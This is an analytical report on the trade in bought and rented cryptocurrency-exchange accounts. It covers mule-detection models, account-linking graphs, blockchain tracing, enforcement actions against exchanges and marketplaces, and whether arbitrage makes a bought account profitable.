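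The researchers trained the system on 2,176 customer records, 1,680 of them labelled as money mules because the police had seized funds or the bank's analysts had confirmed the case. They added unlabelled customers to represent normal behaviour. In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the old rules. The number of alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, which implies roughly 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129.

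In a test on four weeks of data from December 2025, the system missed about one mule in five. The bank accepted this because its analysts could investigate only about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases the system scored each week, and a more sensitive setting would have produced more alerts than they could handle. The true miss rate may be higher, because the test covered only cases that somebody had reviewed. The 89% also depends on the judgment of the analysts, who decided each case after reading a computer-written explanation of why the customer looked suspicious.

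The customer's age was the most influential feature in the system, and older people were more likely to trigger an alert. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recruiters may find older people easier to exploit. The bank leaves out gender and ethnicity but uses age and country of residence, and the researchers acknowledge that such features can lead to discrimination. An exchange that used the same approach might flag many innocent older customers.

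These results are also hard to apply to account rental because the bank trained its system to find money mules by looking for signs of laundering. If Leo rents one account, deposits a modest sum and trades with it for months, his activity may look more like an ordinary investor's than a mule's. The 89% doesn't measure how well the bank, let alone an exchange, would detect him.

### Links between accounts

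An exchange can get much better evidence of account renting by examining accounts together than by examining each separately. Suppose Leo rents five accounts and trades and withdraws only a little from each, so none looks suspicious alone. If he logs in to all five from one laptop and sends their withdrawals to one wallet, those links suggest that one person controls them all.

Exchanges can make such comparisons systematically with a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The points can be accounts, devices, home addresses and counterparties (the people or companies on the other side of a transaction), and a line shows a connection, such as a login from a particular device. In the simplest version, the exchange groups all accounts connected to the same point. Leo's five accounts would be grouped because they all connect to his laptop and his wallet.

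This version makes many mistakes. A married couple may share a laptop, and thousands of students may share a university's internet address. If two customers pay the same large company, the connection means almost nothing. The exchange therefore needs to weigh the connections, such as by giving less importance to a point that many accounts share.

Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, trained a neural network to do the weighing, using bank data rather than exchange data. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, part of India's central bank, had released five years of retail-banking records with about 400 million transactions. The researchers had 94,063 usable labelled accounts, 2.6% of which belonged to confirmed mules.

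Their graph has a point for every account, transaction, customer, counterparty, branch, address and postal code. Two accounts with the same address are two steps apart (account, address, account). Two accounts that paid the same counterparty are four steps apart, because a transaction lies between each account and the counterparty.

Each point in the network starts with a description based on its own data, such as the amount and date of a transaction. The software then updates every point's description in rounds, each time using information from the point's neighbours. After three rounds, an account's description includes information from up to three steps away. This covers another account at the same address and that account's transactions. Where accounts share a counterparty, it covers the other customer's payments but not the other account. The software then turns the final description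 into a probability that the account belongs to a mule.

The researchers tested the trained model on 14,110 accounts that they had kept out of training, including 373 mules. It caught 337 of the mules and wrongly flagged 68 of the 13,737 other accounts, or 0.5%. LightGBM, the same kind of software that OCBC uses, caught 222 mules when given only summaries of each account's own activity. XGBoost, which also had no information about an account's neighbours, caught 236. This suggests that connections between accounts reveal many mules whose own activity looks normal.

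The graph method's advantage depends on how many alerts the bank can investigate. Among the 100 accounts that each method ranked as most suspicious, XGBoost correctly identified 99 mules and the graph method 92. The graph method was more accurate on longer lists, where 68% of its top 500 accounts were mules, compared with 56% for XGBoost. A team that checks only a hundred accounts might do better with XGBoost, which is the simpler tool.

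These figures are weak evidence of how early a bank could act. Ahmad and Deodhar gave the software each mule's history up to one day before the bank's investigation ended, when the stolen money had probably already passed through the account. Honest customers had no investigation, so their histories ran up to the day before their last transaction. The software may have picked up some difference between these two ways of choosing dates. The data also counts every mule the bank never caught as an honest customer.

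The study also left out the evidence that matters most in Leo's case. The researchers dropped the internet-address field because two-thirds of its entries were empty and the rest were nearly all different. Exchanges have collected better data of this kind. Shared internet addresses linked most of the OKX accounts, and a shared device linked the two Chinese customers at Binance. FATF lists the use of one device by different parties as a warning sign. The OKX and Binance cases show that such links can expose a group of borrowed accounts, though no published error rate shows how often the links point to innocent people.

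### Tainted funds on the blockchain

Unlike a bank, an exchange can trace a deposit back through several earlier transfers, because transfers on a blockchain are public. It usually buys this service from a tracing company, which keeps lists of wallets belonging to hackers, scammers and people under sanctions.

The lists go out of date as new wallets appear. After the United Kingdom imposed sanctions on the exchange HTX, the number of its central wallets on one blockchain grew from 32 to more than 750 within two months, according to a researcher at the tracing firm Global Ledger who spoke to ICIJ. An exchange that receives money from a new wallet can't tell that it came from HTX until someone identifies the wallet as HTX's.

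Another approach is to recognise laundering from the pattern of transfers, even when nobody has identified the wallets. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024) tests this on Elliptic2, a collection of cryptocurrency data from the tracing company Elliptic, which also helped pay for the work. The researchers trained software to classify groups of connected wallets as suspicious or not, using only the connections between them. One common pattern was the peeling chain, in which someone sends a little cryptocurrency to one address and the rest to a new address of their own, then repeats this many times. Launderers use peeling chains to break up large sums, but some honest people use them for privacy.

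In the test data, 291 of 12,181 groups were suspicious. The software caught 245 of them and raised 765 false alarms, so about 24% of its alerts were correct.

The researchers then asked a cryptocurrency exchange to check some of their results against its customer records. They chose 52 suspicious groups that ended in deposits at the exchange. The exchange judged 14 of the 52 account holders potentially involved in something illicit, and had firmly connected eight of those 14 with money laundering or fraud. It had found such a connection for fewer than 0.1% of its customers overall.

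*The Shape of Money Laundering* compares the 0.1% with all 14 accounts, or 27%. It is fairer to compare it with the eight accounts linked to laundering or fraud, or 15%, because the 0.1% covers only those two crimes. By that measure, an account that the software picked out was still at least 150 times as likely as an average account to have a known connection to laundering or fraud. The exchange had no evidence against the other 38 accounts, which could mean that they were innocent or that the exchange had missed something.

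An exchange can trace tainted money to an account without learning whether the account was sold or rented. An honest customer who sells a used car for cryptocurrency may unknowingly receive a thief's coins, and a launderer can send stolen money to an account he opened in his own name. A speaker quoted in CryptoRank's coverage of mule accounts in Thailand said the blockchain shows the wallet and the movement, but "we often do not know who actually controls it." To find out who is using an account, the exchange has to combine the blockchain evidence with its records of logins, devices and faces.

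### Asking for the face again

When the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, the exchange can ask for re-verification, such as a new selfie and another liveness check.

This is difficult for a buyer who can't show the owner's face. Before the exchange's deadline, Leo must find the seller, persuade them to find Maria, and hope she still wants to help. Otherwise he has to forge her live image, which is harder than entering a password and may fail.

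Re-verification does little when the identity's owner cooperates, because the owner can show the exchange the right face. In 2021, CoinDesk found an advertisement in which a middleman promised that the people lending their faces were available at any time. The advertisement doesn't prove that they came back for later checks on the same account, but the Ukrainian traders who recommended paying identity owners every month clearly expected to need them again.

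Comparing a user's face with the one on file can also fail against a hybrid identity, in which a criminal has put his own face on a victim's details. Because the face on file is the criminal's, he can pass every later check, and the victim would fail.

More frequent checks would at least make Maria's cooperation more expensive for Leo. At the 2021 rates for one live verification, monthly checks would cost him between $84 and $336 a year, which could be more than he paid for the account. Each check would also give Maria a chance to ask for more money or reclaim the account. But honest customers would also have to take twelve selfies a year, and some would leave.

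An exchange can make the second check harder to pass by asking questions as well as checking the face. If Maria has to explain why she bought a particular token or where the money came from, she needs Leo's help to answer. The exchange can also compare where she took the selfie with where the trading happens. But a family member who manages an elderly parent's savings might produce the same mismatch, and questioning each customer takes staff time.

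### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Sold accounts are probably a small minority at any large exchange, so even a good detector can wrongly flag more accounts than it correctly catches. Suppose a hypothetical exchange has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 have been sold, and its detector catches 90% of the sold accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 4,500 sold accounts and 9,950 others.

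The detector flags 4,500 of the 5,000 sold accounts. It also flags 9,950, or 1%, of the other 995,000. Only 31% of the 14,450 flagged accounts were sold, and the rest belong to honest customers.

Now suppose the exchange asks everyone on the list for a new selfie. Assume that 90% of the people using sold accounts fail, and so do 5% of honest customers, perhaps because their camera is broken or they ignore the message.

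| Stage (assumed figures) | Sold accounts | Honest accounts | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 5,000 | 995,000 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the detector | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Failed the new selfie as well | 4,050 | about 498 | 89% |

With the second check, 89% of flagged accounts are sold accounts, up from 31%. But the check also clears 450 more buyers, so the exchange now misses 950 of the 5,000. The improvement depends on the two checks using different evidence. If the second also relied on the customer's location, most of the honest travellers whom the detector had flagged would fail again.

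An exchange might not notice how many more sold accounts it misses when the original owners help buyers pass the selfie check. If the owner is on call and passes the selfie for 40% of the flagged sold accounts, the check catches 2,430 sold accounts instead of 4,050, and misses 2,570 of the 5,000, more than half. The 498 honest customers still fail. The share of sold accounts among the failures drops only from 89% to 83%, so the exchange's closures still look accurate.

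The same arithmetic applies to published results. In the Indian bank data, where 2.6% of the sampled accounts were mules, 83% of the accounts flagged by the graph method were mules. With the same error rates, about 48% of flagged accounts would be mules if mules made up 0.5% of all accounts, and about 15% if they made up 0.1%.

Alerts also take time to review. OCBC's three analysts together reviewed about 100 cases a week. At that pace, 14,450 alerts would take them nearly three years. An exchange can rank accounts and review the most suspicious first, or it can let software restrict accounts automatically and correct mistakes later. The second approach is faster, but it wrongly restricts more customers.

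### The Kraken locks of August 2026

In August 2026, Kraken's automatic screening for sanctioned money locked the accounts of customers who had done nothing wrong. Kraken did not accuse these customers of selling their accounts, but a system that used tainted deposits to detect sold accounts could make the same mistake.

Between 17 and 24 August, someone sent roughly 12,000 transfers, each worth between a few cents and a few dollars, to addresses linked to Kraken. Chepkova (2026), in *12,000 Tiny Transfers Put Kraken's Compliance Controls to the Test*, takes the count from the tracing company Arkham Intelligence, which connected the sending wallet to HTX. The United Kingdom and the European Union had both sanctioned HTX. Kraken's software identified the money as coming from a sanctioned source and locked the accounts that received it.

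The customers could not have prevented this, because anyone who knows a blockchain address can send money to it. Binance has told ICIJ that it cannot block incoming deposits either, because the technology does not allow it. Unlock Blockchain, a cryptocurrency news site, points out that a bank can generally reject a transfer before it reaches the customer, but an exchange can only decide what to do with the money once it has arrived.

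Kraken restored customers' access and kept holding the sanctioned funds. That is a better response than locking the whole account, because an unsolicited deposit is not evidence about the customer who receives it. In *Kraken Says 'Dust Attack' From Sanctioned HTX Wallet Locked Out Customers*, Di Salvo quotes the company as saying the senders "likely expect" such a deposit to trigger "a full account lock". If the transfers averaged a dollar each, the campaign would have cost about $12,000 plus fees.

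Nobody has established who was behind it. HTX denied responsibility and said it was investigating whether someone had misidentified the wallet or a third party had acted maliciously. Arkham identified the wallet from addresses that HTX had published to show its reserves, which is decent evidence of who owns the wallet but does not show who sent the money.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. Chepkova reports that Kraken did not disclose how many customers it had locked out or how much money it still held. The number of customers can't be inferred from the number of transfers, since one customer could have received several. An earlier batch suggests that small transfers can lead to much larger freezes. It had only 166 small transfers, 15 of them to addresses later linked to Kraken, but Unlock Blockchain reports that about $4.2 million in associated funds were frozen during reviews.

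A Coinbase customer reportedly had a similar complaint. COIN360, a cryptocurrency data site, repeats a pseudonymous trader's claim that Coinbase demanded an explanation for an unexpected deposit of 7.5 USDT from a wallet tagged as HTX's. One unidentified person's claim is weak evidence, but it fits what happened at Kraken.

Someone had already used this tactic in 2022. The day after the US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, they sent small amounts of cryptocurrency through it to celebrities, including the comedian Jimmy Fallon and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong. Di Salvo reports that the US authorities said they would not prosecute the recipients. Exchanges could therefore have known for four years that an unwanted deposit might come from a sanctioned source.

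Even a short freeze can cost a customer money if it stops them from selling while prices fall. The law firm Irwin Mitchell says that most reviews are legitimate and end once the customer supplies the right documents, but that some delays become excessive. Exchanges often send standard messages that don't explain what triggered the freeze or how long it will last, so an honest customer may not know what to disprove.

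### How many accounts do exchanges close?

Exchanges rarely publish how many accounts they close as mule accounts or how many of those they later reopen. The closest figure comes from Thailand and covers the whole industry.

Thai cryptocurrency companies froze 47,692 mule accounts in 2025, according to *Thailand Freezes 10,000 Crypto Mule Accounts* (2026), a news story on the website of the exchange MEXC. The Thai Digital Asset Operators Trade Association says they froze more than 10,000 others under a new anti-laundering measure called the "Speed Bump". Altcoinlog's *Thailand Has Now Frozen Nearly 58,000 Crypto Mule Accounts Since 2025* adds the two figures.

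The 58,000 frozen accounts are suspected mule accounts, which can include accounts that fraud victims used on a scammer's instructions as well as accounts that were sold. Companies can release frozen accounts, and the reports don't say how many they later released. A high total could mean that Thailand has many mules, that its exchanges are good at finding them, or that the new measure catches many honest people. If 31% of the frozen accounts were real mule accounts, as on the detector's list in the assumed example, there would be about 18,000. If 89% were, as on the list after the second check, there would be nearly 52,000.

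## Do prosecutions, fines and marketplace closures reduce the trade?

Thai companies froze 58,000 accounts, but the sellers may open more. Governments have tried to shrink the trade itself by punishing people who lend accounts, acting against exchanges that accept customers without identity checks, and closing the markets where sellers find buyers. There is fairly good evidence of where business went after some of these actions, but much less evidence of whether the total amount fell.

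### Punishing the lender

If Maria knows that Leo is laundering money, prosecutors in most countries can charge her with helping him. She is harder to convict if she says she never asked what he was doing, so some Asian countries have made it an offence to hand over the account or its credentials.

Thailand has the most direct law, an emergency decree of March 2023 that made it a crime to open a bank account for someone else, or let someone else use one, if the holder knew or should have known that it would be used for a crime. A second decree extended the rules to cryptocurrency accounts from April 2025. Since February 2024, Singapore's Computer Misuse Act has punished people who give away their Singpass credentials when they have reason to expect a crime. In South Korea, customers who want to trade in won need a bank account in the same name as their exchange account, and the Electronic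 Financial Transactions Act forbids lending that bank account's card or password.

| Country | How the law reaches an exchange account | Maximum penalty for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Covers cryptocurrency accounts directly | Three years in prison and 300,000 baht (about $9,000) |
| Singapore | Covers the digital identity that can open accounts | Three years and S$10,000 (about US$7,700), plus possible caning since the end of 2025 |
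| South Korea | Covers the bank account linked to the exchange account | Five years or 30 million won (about $20,000) |

These penalties are large compared with what lenders earn. The Thai couple arrested in June 2026 received 2,500 baht per account, and the maximum fine is 300,000 baht, or 120 times that. If a lender thought only about money and expected the maximum fine if caught, a 1 in 120 chance of being caught would cancel out the payment. Courts often impose less than the maximum, but prison is a further deterrent.

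Only people who know the law and understand what they are selling can make that calculation. A recruit who has signed a contract with a fake company doesn't weigh the fine, because she thinks she has a job. Sellers like Maria are the easiest to deter, and they also have the most reason to hide what they have done.

Counts of arrests and frozen accounts can't show whether the laws deter anyone. Singapore's police investigated 49 people over cryptocurrency accounts or Singpass credentials in May 2025, more than a year after the Singpass offence took effect, so some people were evidently willing to take the risk, but nobody knows how many others decided against it. In Thailand, 47,692 accounts were frozen in 2025, but there is no comparable earlier figure. The 2025 decree also gave exchanges a new reason to look for mules by allowing victims to recover losses from companies that neglected their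 duties, so the number of frozen accounts could rise even if the trade were shrinking.

Recruiters can also go abroad. The scam network at OKX used Vietnamese documents and logged in from the Philippines, and buyers in China got World IDs from people scanned in Cambodia and Africa. If an exchange accepts documents from a hundred countries, a harsh law in one of them may do little more than raise the price of that country's accounts.

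A penalty on lending may even protect Leo in one respect, because Maria has more reason to stay quiet if reclaiming the account from him could lead to three years in prison for her. A promise not to prosecute lenders who report an account early would give her less reason to stay quiet, although some people might then sell accounts, report them and keep the money.

### When the exchange helps the customer cheat

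OKX, which later reported the scam network's 144 accounts, let retail customers open accounts and trade without proving who they were until late 2022. In February 2025 its operating company pleaded guilty in a federal court in New York to running an unlicensed money transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. According to the US Justice Department, OKX officially barred Americans from 2017 onward but sought their business anyway, and American customers made over $1 trillion in transactions.

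Some OKX staff helped customers get past the checks it had. According to the Justice Department, an employee told a prospective American customer in April 2023 to enter a random country, such as the United Arab Emirates, and made-up digits for the identity number. A customer who gets that advice doesn't need to buy an account from someone else for $250. OKX attributed the case to old gaps in its compliance and said Americans had been a small share of its customers.

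The scam network was moving money through its OKX accounts in the summer of 2023, after OKX had tightened its sign-up rules. The stricter rules may be why somebody had to gather and photograph so many account holders. If so, the improvement in KYC also created work for identity mules. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but this is only one network, and its organisers may have wanted many names for other reasons.

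### The case against MEXC

Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority, VARA (2026), announced on 22 June that it had fined MX Global Ltd., the operator of the exchange MEXC. It found that MEXC had served customers in Dubai without a licence from 2022 to April 2026 and had admitted users without the KYC checks that UAE law requires. VARA did not publish the size of the fine, the number of users or which checks MEXC had skipped. It said that MEXC had cooperated fully, obeyed the order to stop, and planned to apply for a licence.

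A month earlier, regulators in Seychelles, where the operator is incorporated, had concluded that it had no licence there either. FSA Seychelles' *FSA Takes Enforcement Action Against MX Global Ltd* describes how long it took to establish who ran the platform. A previous company, MEXC Global LTD, came off the register in August 2023 and ceased to exist in December 2024, but the exchange kept operating. The regulator publicly named the dissolved company twice in 2025, and the real operator did not come forward.

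The American action was far broader. On 6 November 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, ordered American financial institutions to stop sending or receiving funds involving MEXC. The Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Severs MEXC Global’s Access to the U.S. Financial System* reports that MEXC facilitated at least $16 billion in illicit finance. The order also covers successor companies, so MEXC should not be able to escape it just by changing its name.

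On 4 December, FinCEN postponed the start of the ban from 10 December to 9 January 2027 and changed nothing else, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026). It had moved faster in 2024 against PM2BTC, a smaller Russian exchange. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. takes action against Russian crypto exchange* (2024) reports that the ban on PM2BTC, under the same law, took effect immediately.

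Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the $16.7 Billion Crypto Pipeline Treasury Says Helped Russia Evade Sanctions* (2026) breaks down FinCEN's estimate for May 2021 to May 2026. About $1.87 billion had some exposure to Iran, including roughly $1 billion in direct dealings with more than 40 Iranian exchanges. About $1.99 billion involved cybercriminals, and about $350,000 went to Sim Hyon Sop, the North Korean bank representative who also received money from remote IT workers. *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* adds nearly $1.5 billion linked to evading sanctions on Russia.

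The Iranian, cybercrime and Russian sums come to about $5.4 billion, only a third of the total. Dealings with other exchanges may make up much of the rest. FinCEN found more than $13 billion in direct transactions with at least four exchanges under British sanctions, but it counted those over a longer period. Bureaucracy Times rightly warns against adding that figure to the others.

None of these sums measures the use of bought accounts. A transfer between MEXC and an Iranian exchange could come from an Iranian who signed up in his own name, someone who rented an account, or an ordinary customer paying a friend. Bureaucracy Times notes that the published order does not establish whether criminals hid behind intermediaries, MEXC screened them badly, or MEXC knowingly tolerated the risk. No court has tested the agency's findings.

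MEXC's chief executive, Vugar Usi, replied that the order "does not freeze or seize any assets held on MEXC" and that deposits, withdrawals and trading would continue. He also said the exchange had started an outside review of its controls. Stone (2026) reports this reply in *MEXC Is Being Cut Off From US Banks* and confirms that the order does not freeze accounts.

Other exchanges reacted before the ban began. Stone also reports that Binance said it would decline transfers to MEXC and hold deposits from it for review, and that the founder of OKX warned customers that funds sent directly from MEXC might be frozen. These restrictions may matter more than the order itself to customers outside the United States, because money they can't move to another large exchange is harder to spend.

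Despite the earlier actions, MEXC was still processing more than $1 billion a day in September 2026, three months after Dubai's fine. But Dubai is only one market, and without a figure from before June, nobody can tell whether MEXC lost any customers because of the fine.

### Why a weak exchange makes buying an account unnecessary

Leo pays for Maria's account because the exchange checks identity. At an exchange that doesn't, he could sign up under any name for free, without the risk that Maria would take the account back. He would still buy an account at a stricter exchange if he needed its prices, its link to a bank, or its reputation with other exchanges.

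Enforcement against exchanges with weak identity checks can increase demand for bought accounts. Suppose an exchange with 1,000 users has no identity checks, and a regulator forces it to introduce them. If 500 users stop trading, 300 move to decentralised exchanges and 200 buy accounts elsewhere, account sellers gain 200 customers, but 800 fewer people trade on centralised exchanges without giving their real identity. Counting only account sales would miss this reduction and make the policy look like a failure.

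A fall in account sales is bad news if the cause is a new exchange that doesn't check identities. Penalties for people who lend their accounts and stricter checks at exchanges work best together. The penalties achieve little while an unchecked exchange is open, and stricter checks at one exchange achieve less while accounts at its competitors sell for a few hundred dollars.

The 2023 price list fits this argument, since a barely verified Paxful account cost far less than a verified Kraken account. But it is poor evidence because the two companies also offered quite different services.

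### What happened after Huione closed?

Guarantee marketplaces, where an operator holds the buyer's payment until delivery, have provided the best test of whether closing a market reduces the trade. In May 2025 FinCEN proposed cutting off the Cambodian company Huione Group from American banks. Telegram then removed many channels belonging to Huione's marketplace, by then called Haowang Guarantee, and to its rival Xinbi.

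Huione's marketplace did not recover. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* reports that the marketplace tried to move its customers to another messaging app, but few followed and its transactions fell by almost 100%. Activity at Tudou Guarantee, which took in many of Huione's merchants before closing, dropped by about 74%.

FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025), a rule made final in October 2025, bars American institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for the group. Foreign financial firms use these accounts to get access to dollars. According to Orrick's *Federal agencies take coordinated action to disrupt alleged scam network* (2026), FinCEN believes that a newly licensed Cambodian payment company effectively took over the role of Huione's payment business after the rule came out. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury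 Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* identifies the company as H-Pay Service. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending the rule to H-Pay Service and any later successor, and the FBI seized infrastructure that Huione had used.

Xinbi reopened on Telegram using its original channels and names. TRM Labs found that Xinbi's daily inflows were nearly twice as high on 22 December as on 12 May 2025, the day before Telegram removed it. By January 2026 Xinbi was also moving customers to a different messaging app and its own wallet service, so another Telegram ban would hurt it less.

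The headline figure of $17.9 billion is weaker evidence of survival than the doubling, because it includes everything Xinbi handled before the crackdown. Xinbi's wallets had received about $8.9 billion, almost exactly half of the $17.9 billion, so the larger number probably counts most of the money once when it arrived and again when it left. (The same article also gives a total of at least $16.4 billion since 2022.)

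Xinbi's growth looks like displacement, meaning that customers took their business elsewhere. TRM Labs describes a redistribution in which Xinbi and a group of smaller services gained market share. But a marketplace can gain share, and even double in size, while the whole market shrinks. Suppose, using invented figures, that Huione had handled $60 million a day, and Tudou and Xinbi $20 million each. After the changes that TRM Labs measured, Huione would handle almost nothing, Tudou about $5 million and Xinbi $40 million, so their combined business would have fallen from $100 million to about $45 million a day. The other $55 million might have stopped or moved to small services and private chats, where activity is much harder to trace.

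TRM Labs argues that closures are worthwhile even if some customers move. A marketplace's wallets mix many people's money, so investigators can follow a launderer more easily once he has to work without a marketplace. Closures also damage trust. Administrators on replacement platforms complained of being overwhelmed and warned customers to expect slower, worse service. TRM Labs sells tracing services to investigators, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for a trade in which neither party can go to court.

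Vendors lose their security deposits if a marketplace closes without returning them, and they must find more money to start again. TRM Labs reports deposits in the thousands of dollars for cybercrime services, and in the tens of thousands for laundering and currency exchange. One small trading desk paid 10,500 USDT to open its shop. Repeated closures could drive out small vendors while large ones carry on, leaving fewer sellers but not necessarily fewer accounts for sale.

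All these totals cover everything the marketplaces sell. Verified accounts could have become scarcer while laundering recovered, or the other way round.

### Telling displacement from deterrence

Price data would help to distinguish between the explanations, but only if combined with data on how many accounts are sold and how long each one lasts. The table shows the pattern each cause should produce if nothing else changes.

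| What happened | Price of an account | Accounts sold | How long each lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people are willing to lend | Rises | Fall | Little change |
| Sellers move to another marketplace | Rises briefly, then returns | Recover elsewhere | Little change |
| Exchanges close accounts sooner | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall | Falls |
| A weak exchange starts checking identity | Rises at other exchanges | Rise at other exchanges | Little change |

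A price increase alone can have several explanations. When the listed price of a Kraken account jumped between 2022 and 2023, the trade could have shrunk because fewer people were willing to lend accounts, or grown because more buyers wanted them.

Closing accounts sooner can raise or lower sales, depending on how much trading is worth to the buyer. A $350 account costs about $12 a day if it lasts 30 days and $50 a day if it lasts seven. Someone who needs 300 days of use would have to buy 43 accounts instead of ten, and would pay sellers about $15,000 instead of $3,500. If he kept trading anyway, better detection would make the sellers richer and draw in more identity mules. If trading was worth less than $50 a day to him, he would stop, and sales would fall. Earlier closure would barely affect launderers who use an account for an hour.

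A fair test of Thailand's decree would compare how prices changed after April 2025 for Thai accounts and for accounts from neighbouring countries at the same exchanges. If Thai accounts became more expensive and scarcer while the others stayed the same, the law probably deterred some holders. If sales of Vietnamese or Cambodian accounts rose by as much as sales of Thai ones fell, producers had moved their recruiting to those countries. The published price lists mostly omit the holder's country, so they can't be used for this comparison.

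Exchanges have better information on how long accounts last, because they know when each account opened, when its devices changed and when they closed it. They could publish averages without revealing how they detect sales. Those averages would leave out accounts that were never caught, so bought accounts would tend to look shorter-lived than they are. Researchers could avoid that gap by buying a sample of accounts and recording when each stopped working, but they would be paying the sellers and, in some countries, breaking the law.

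## What would a bought account be worth to an automated trader?

Suppose Leo wants to trade rather than launder money. His software monitors prices and places orders automatically around the clock. It can already use any decentralised exchange. Maria's account would give it access to larger markets and a link to a bank. It would also allow trades that need a centralised and a decentralised exchange at once.

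### What lies behind the identity check

Centralised exchanges still handle most trading. In September they had $1.13 trillion in spot trades, in which people buy and sell the assets themselves, while decentralised exchanges had $279 billion, according to EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume* (2026). Binance alone may rival all decentralised exchanges combined. CoinGecko figures in EconoTimes' *Binance’s Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026) imply that it averaged about $235 billion a month in the third quarter, though data companies count different sets of exchanges.

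A large order moves the price against the trader who places it, but moves it less where many other people are trading. For a $10,000 order in a major coin, the gap may be small. The Block's *DEXs capture record 24% of spot crypto trading as CEX volumes sink* (2026) says better routing software has closed most of it. A deep market is worth most to someone trading millions, but trades that large would stand out in Maria's account.

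Blockchain fees, called gas, used to be a stronger reason to prefer centralised exchanges. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites Barbon and Ranaldo's finding that gas made centralised exchanges cheaper for all but large trades. A flat $10 fee, for example, is 10% of a $100 trade but 0.01% of a $100,000 one. That research dates from 2021, according to *Price Discovery in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2025). Some newer blockchains now charge well under a dollar per trade.

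A decentralised exchange can't pay dollars into a bank. *Cryptocurrency Trading Fees*, from Binance's American affiliate, Binance.US, advertises free bank transfers in both directions. To use these, Leo may need to borrow Maria's bank account too, as he would in South Korea. He doesn't need a bank if he is content to keep his profits in cryptocurrency.

### One trade, with assumed prices

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is more expensive. *Second Thoughts* (2026) describes arbitrage between centralised and decentralised exchanges as one of the most active sources of decentralised trading on Ethereum, a large blockchain. Prices on the two kinds of exchange diverge because a centralised exchange updates its prices almost continuously, while a decentralised one updates them only with each new block of transactions.

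Say ether costs $2,000 on a decentralised exchange and $2,004 on a centralised one. Leo keeps $10,000 in stablecoins in his own wallet and five ether in Maria's account. His software buys five ether with the stablecoins. Once the blockchain confirms the purchase, the software sells the five ether in Maria's account for $10,020. Leo still has five ether, and he has $20 more than before.

Assume he pays the decentralised exchange 0.05%, or $5, and another $3 for the blockchain fee and an early place in the block. That leaves $12 before the centralised exchange takes its fee. Binance (2024) lists a fee of 0.1% for ordinary customers, or 0.075% if they pay it in BNB, a cryptocurrency associated with the exchange. The largest customers pay as little as 0.01725%.

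| Price gap on five ether | Profit at 0.1% | Profit at 0.075% | Profit at 0.01725% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (0.2%) | $2.00 | $4.50 | $10.30 |
| $15 (0.15%) | –$3.00 | –$0.50 | $5.30 |
| $10 (0.1%) | –$8.00 | –$5.50 | $0.30 |

(Profits are rounded to the nearest ten cents.) An ordinary customer needs a gap of about 0.18% to break even, and the largest customers need just under 0.1%. The largest customers will therefore often close a gap before it becomes wide enough for Leo.

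The purchase can also fail. *Second Thoughts* lists the usual reasons: another trader got there first, the payment for priority was too low, the order arrived late, or the company assembling the block left it out. After a successful trade, Leo's money is in the wrong places, with dollars in Maria's account and ether in his wallet. He has to wait for a gap in the opposite direction or move the assets back, which takes time and uses up the account's withdrawal limit.

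Real price gaps can be too small for a customer paying ordinary fees to profit from. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026) measured this arbitrage on Base, a fast, cheap blockchain built on Ethereum. After Base began processing trades every 200 milliseconds instead of every two seconds, arbitrageurs made 1,728 trades a day, averaging $7,400 each. The trades earned $7,200 a day, or about $4.20 each, before daily blockchain fees of $900 and any fee at the centralised exchange. Binance's ordinary 0.1% fee on a trade of that size is $7.40, so an ordinary customer would have lost money on the average trade. At Binance's lowest rate the fee is $1.30, which would have left about $2.40 after the blockchain fee.

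Fees are just as important for arbitrage within a single exchange. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies traders who exchange one coin for another through a third because this gives them slightly more than a direct trade. On Binance, these trades would have earned more than $73 million without fees. Two fees of at most 0.024% each, a rate for very large customers, cut that to $31.2 million. Ordinary customers pay about four times that rate.

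### Who earns the money?

*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of profits. It covers Ethereum from August 2023 to March 2025 and identifies 7.2 million arbitrages by 19 major traders, with a total volume of $241.7 billion. The traders earned an estimated $233.8 million, or about 0.097% of that volume.

They kept only about $90 million of it. The other $144 million went to block builders, which assemble transactions into blocks and decide their order. A trader who wants to be first pays the builder, and competition can push that payment close to the full value of the trade.

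Three traders took 73% of the total over the whole period and about 90% by early 2025. Only 12 of the 19 traders were still active by October 2024. Two of the top three, Wintermute and SCP, had their own block builders, and the third apparently had an exclusive arrangement with one. An exchange account in Maria's name would not get Leo a block builder, so even with the lowest fees he would be competing against firms with a large advantage on the blockchain.

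Wu and colleagues could see only the blockchain half of each trade. They inferred the other half from Binance's prices, assuming that each trader usually sold when its typical return peaked, which for Wintermute was 1.5 seconds after the block was due. They also assumed that everyone paid Binance's lowest fee, and they ignored how far the traders' own sales moved the price. They therefore treat their profit estimates as upper bounds for the trades they found, though they may have missed others.

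The ordinary fee is 0.08275 percentage points higher than the lowest one, which comes to $200 million on $241.7 billion. If the traders had paid the ordinary fee and still made the same trades and the same payments to builders, they would have lost about $110 million instead of keeping $90 million. In practice, they would have skipped most of the trades.

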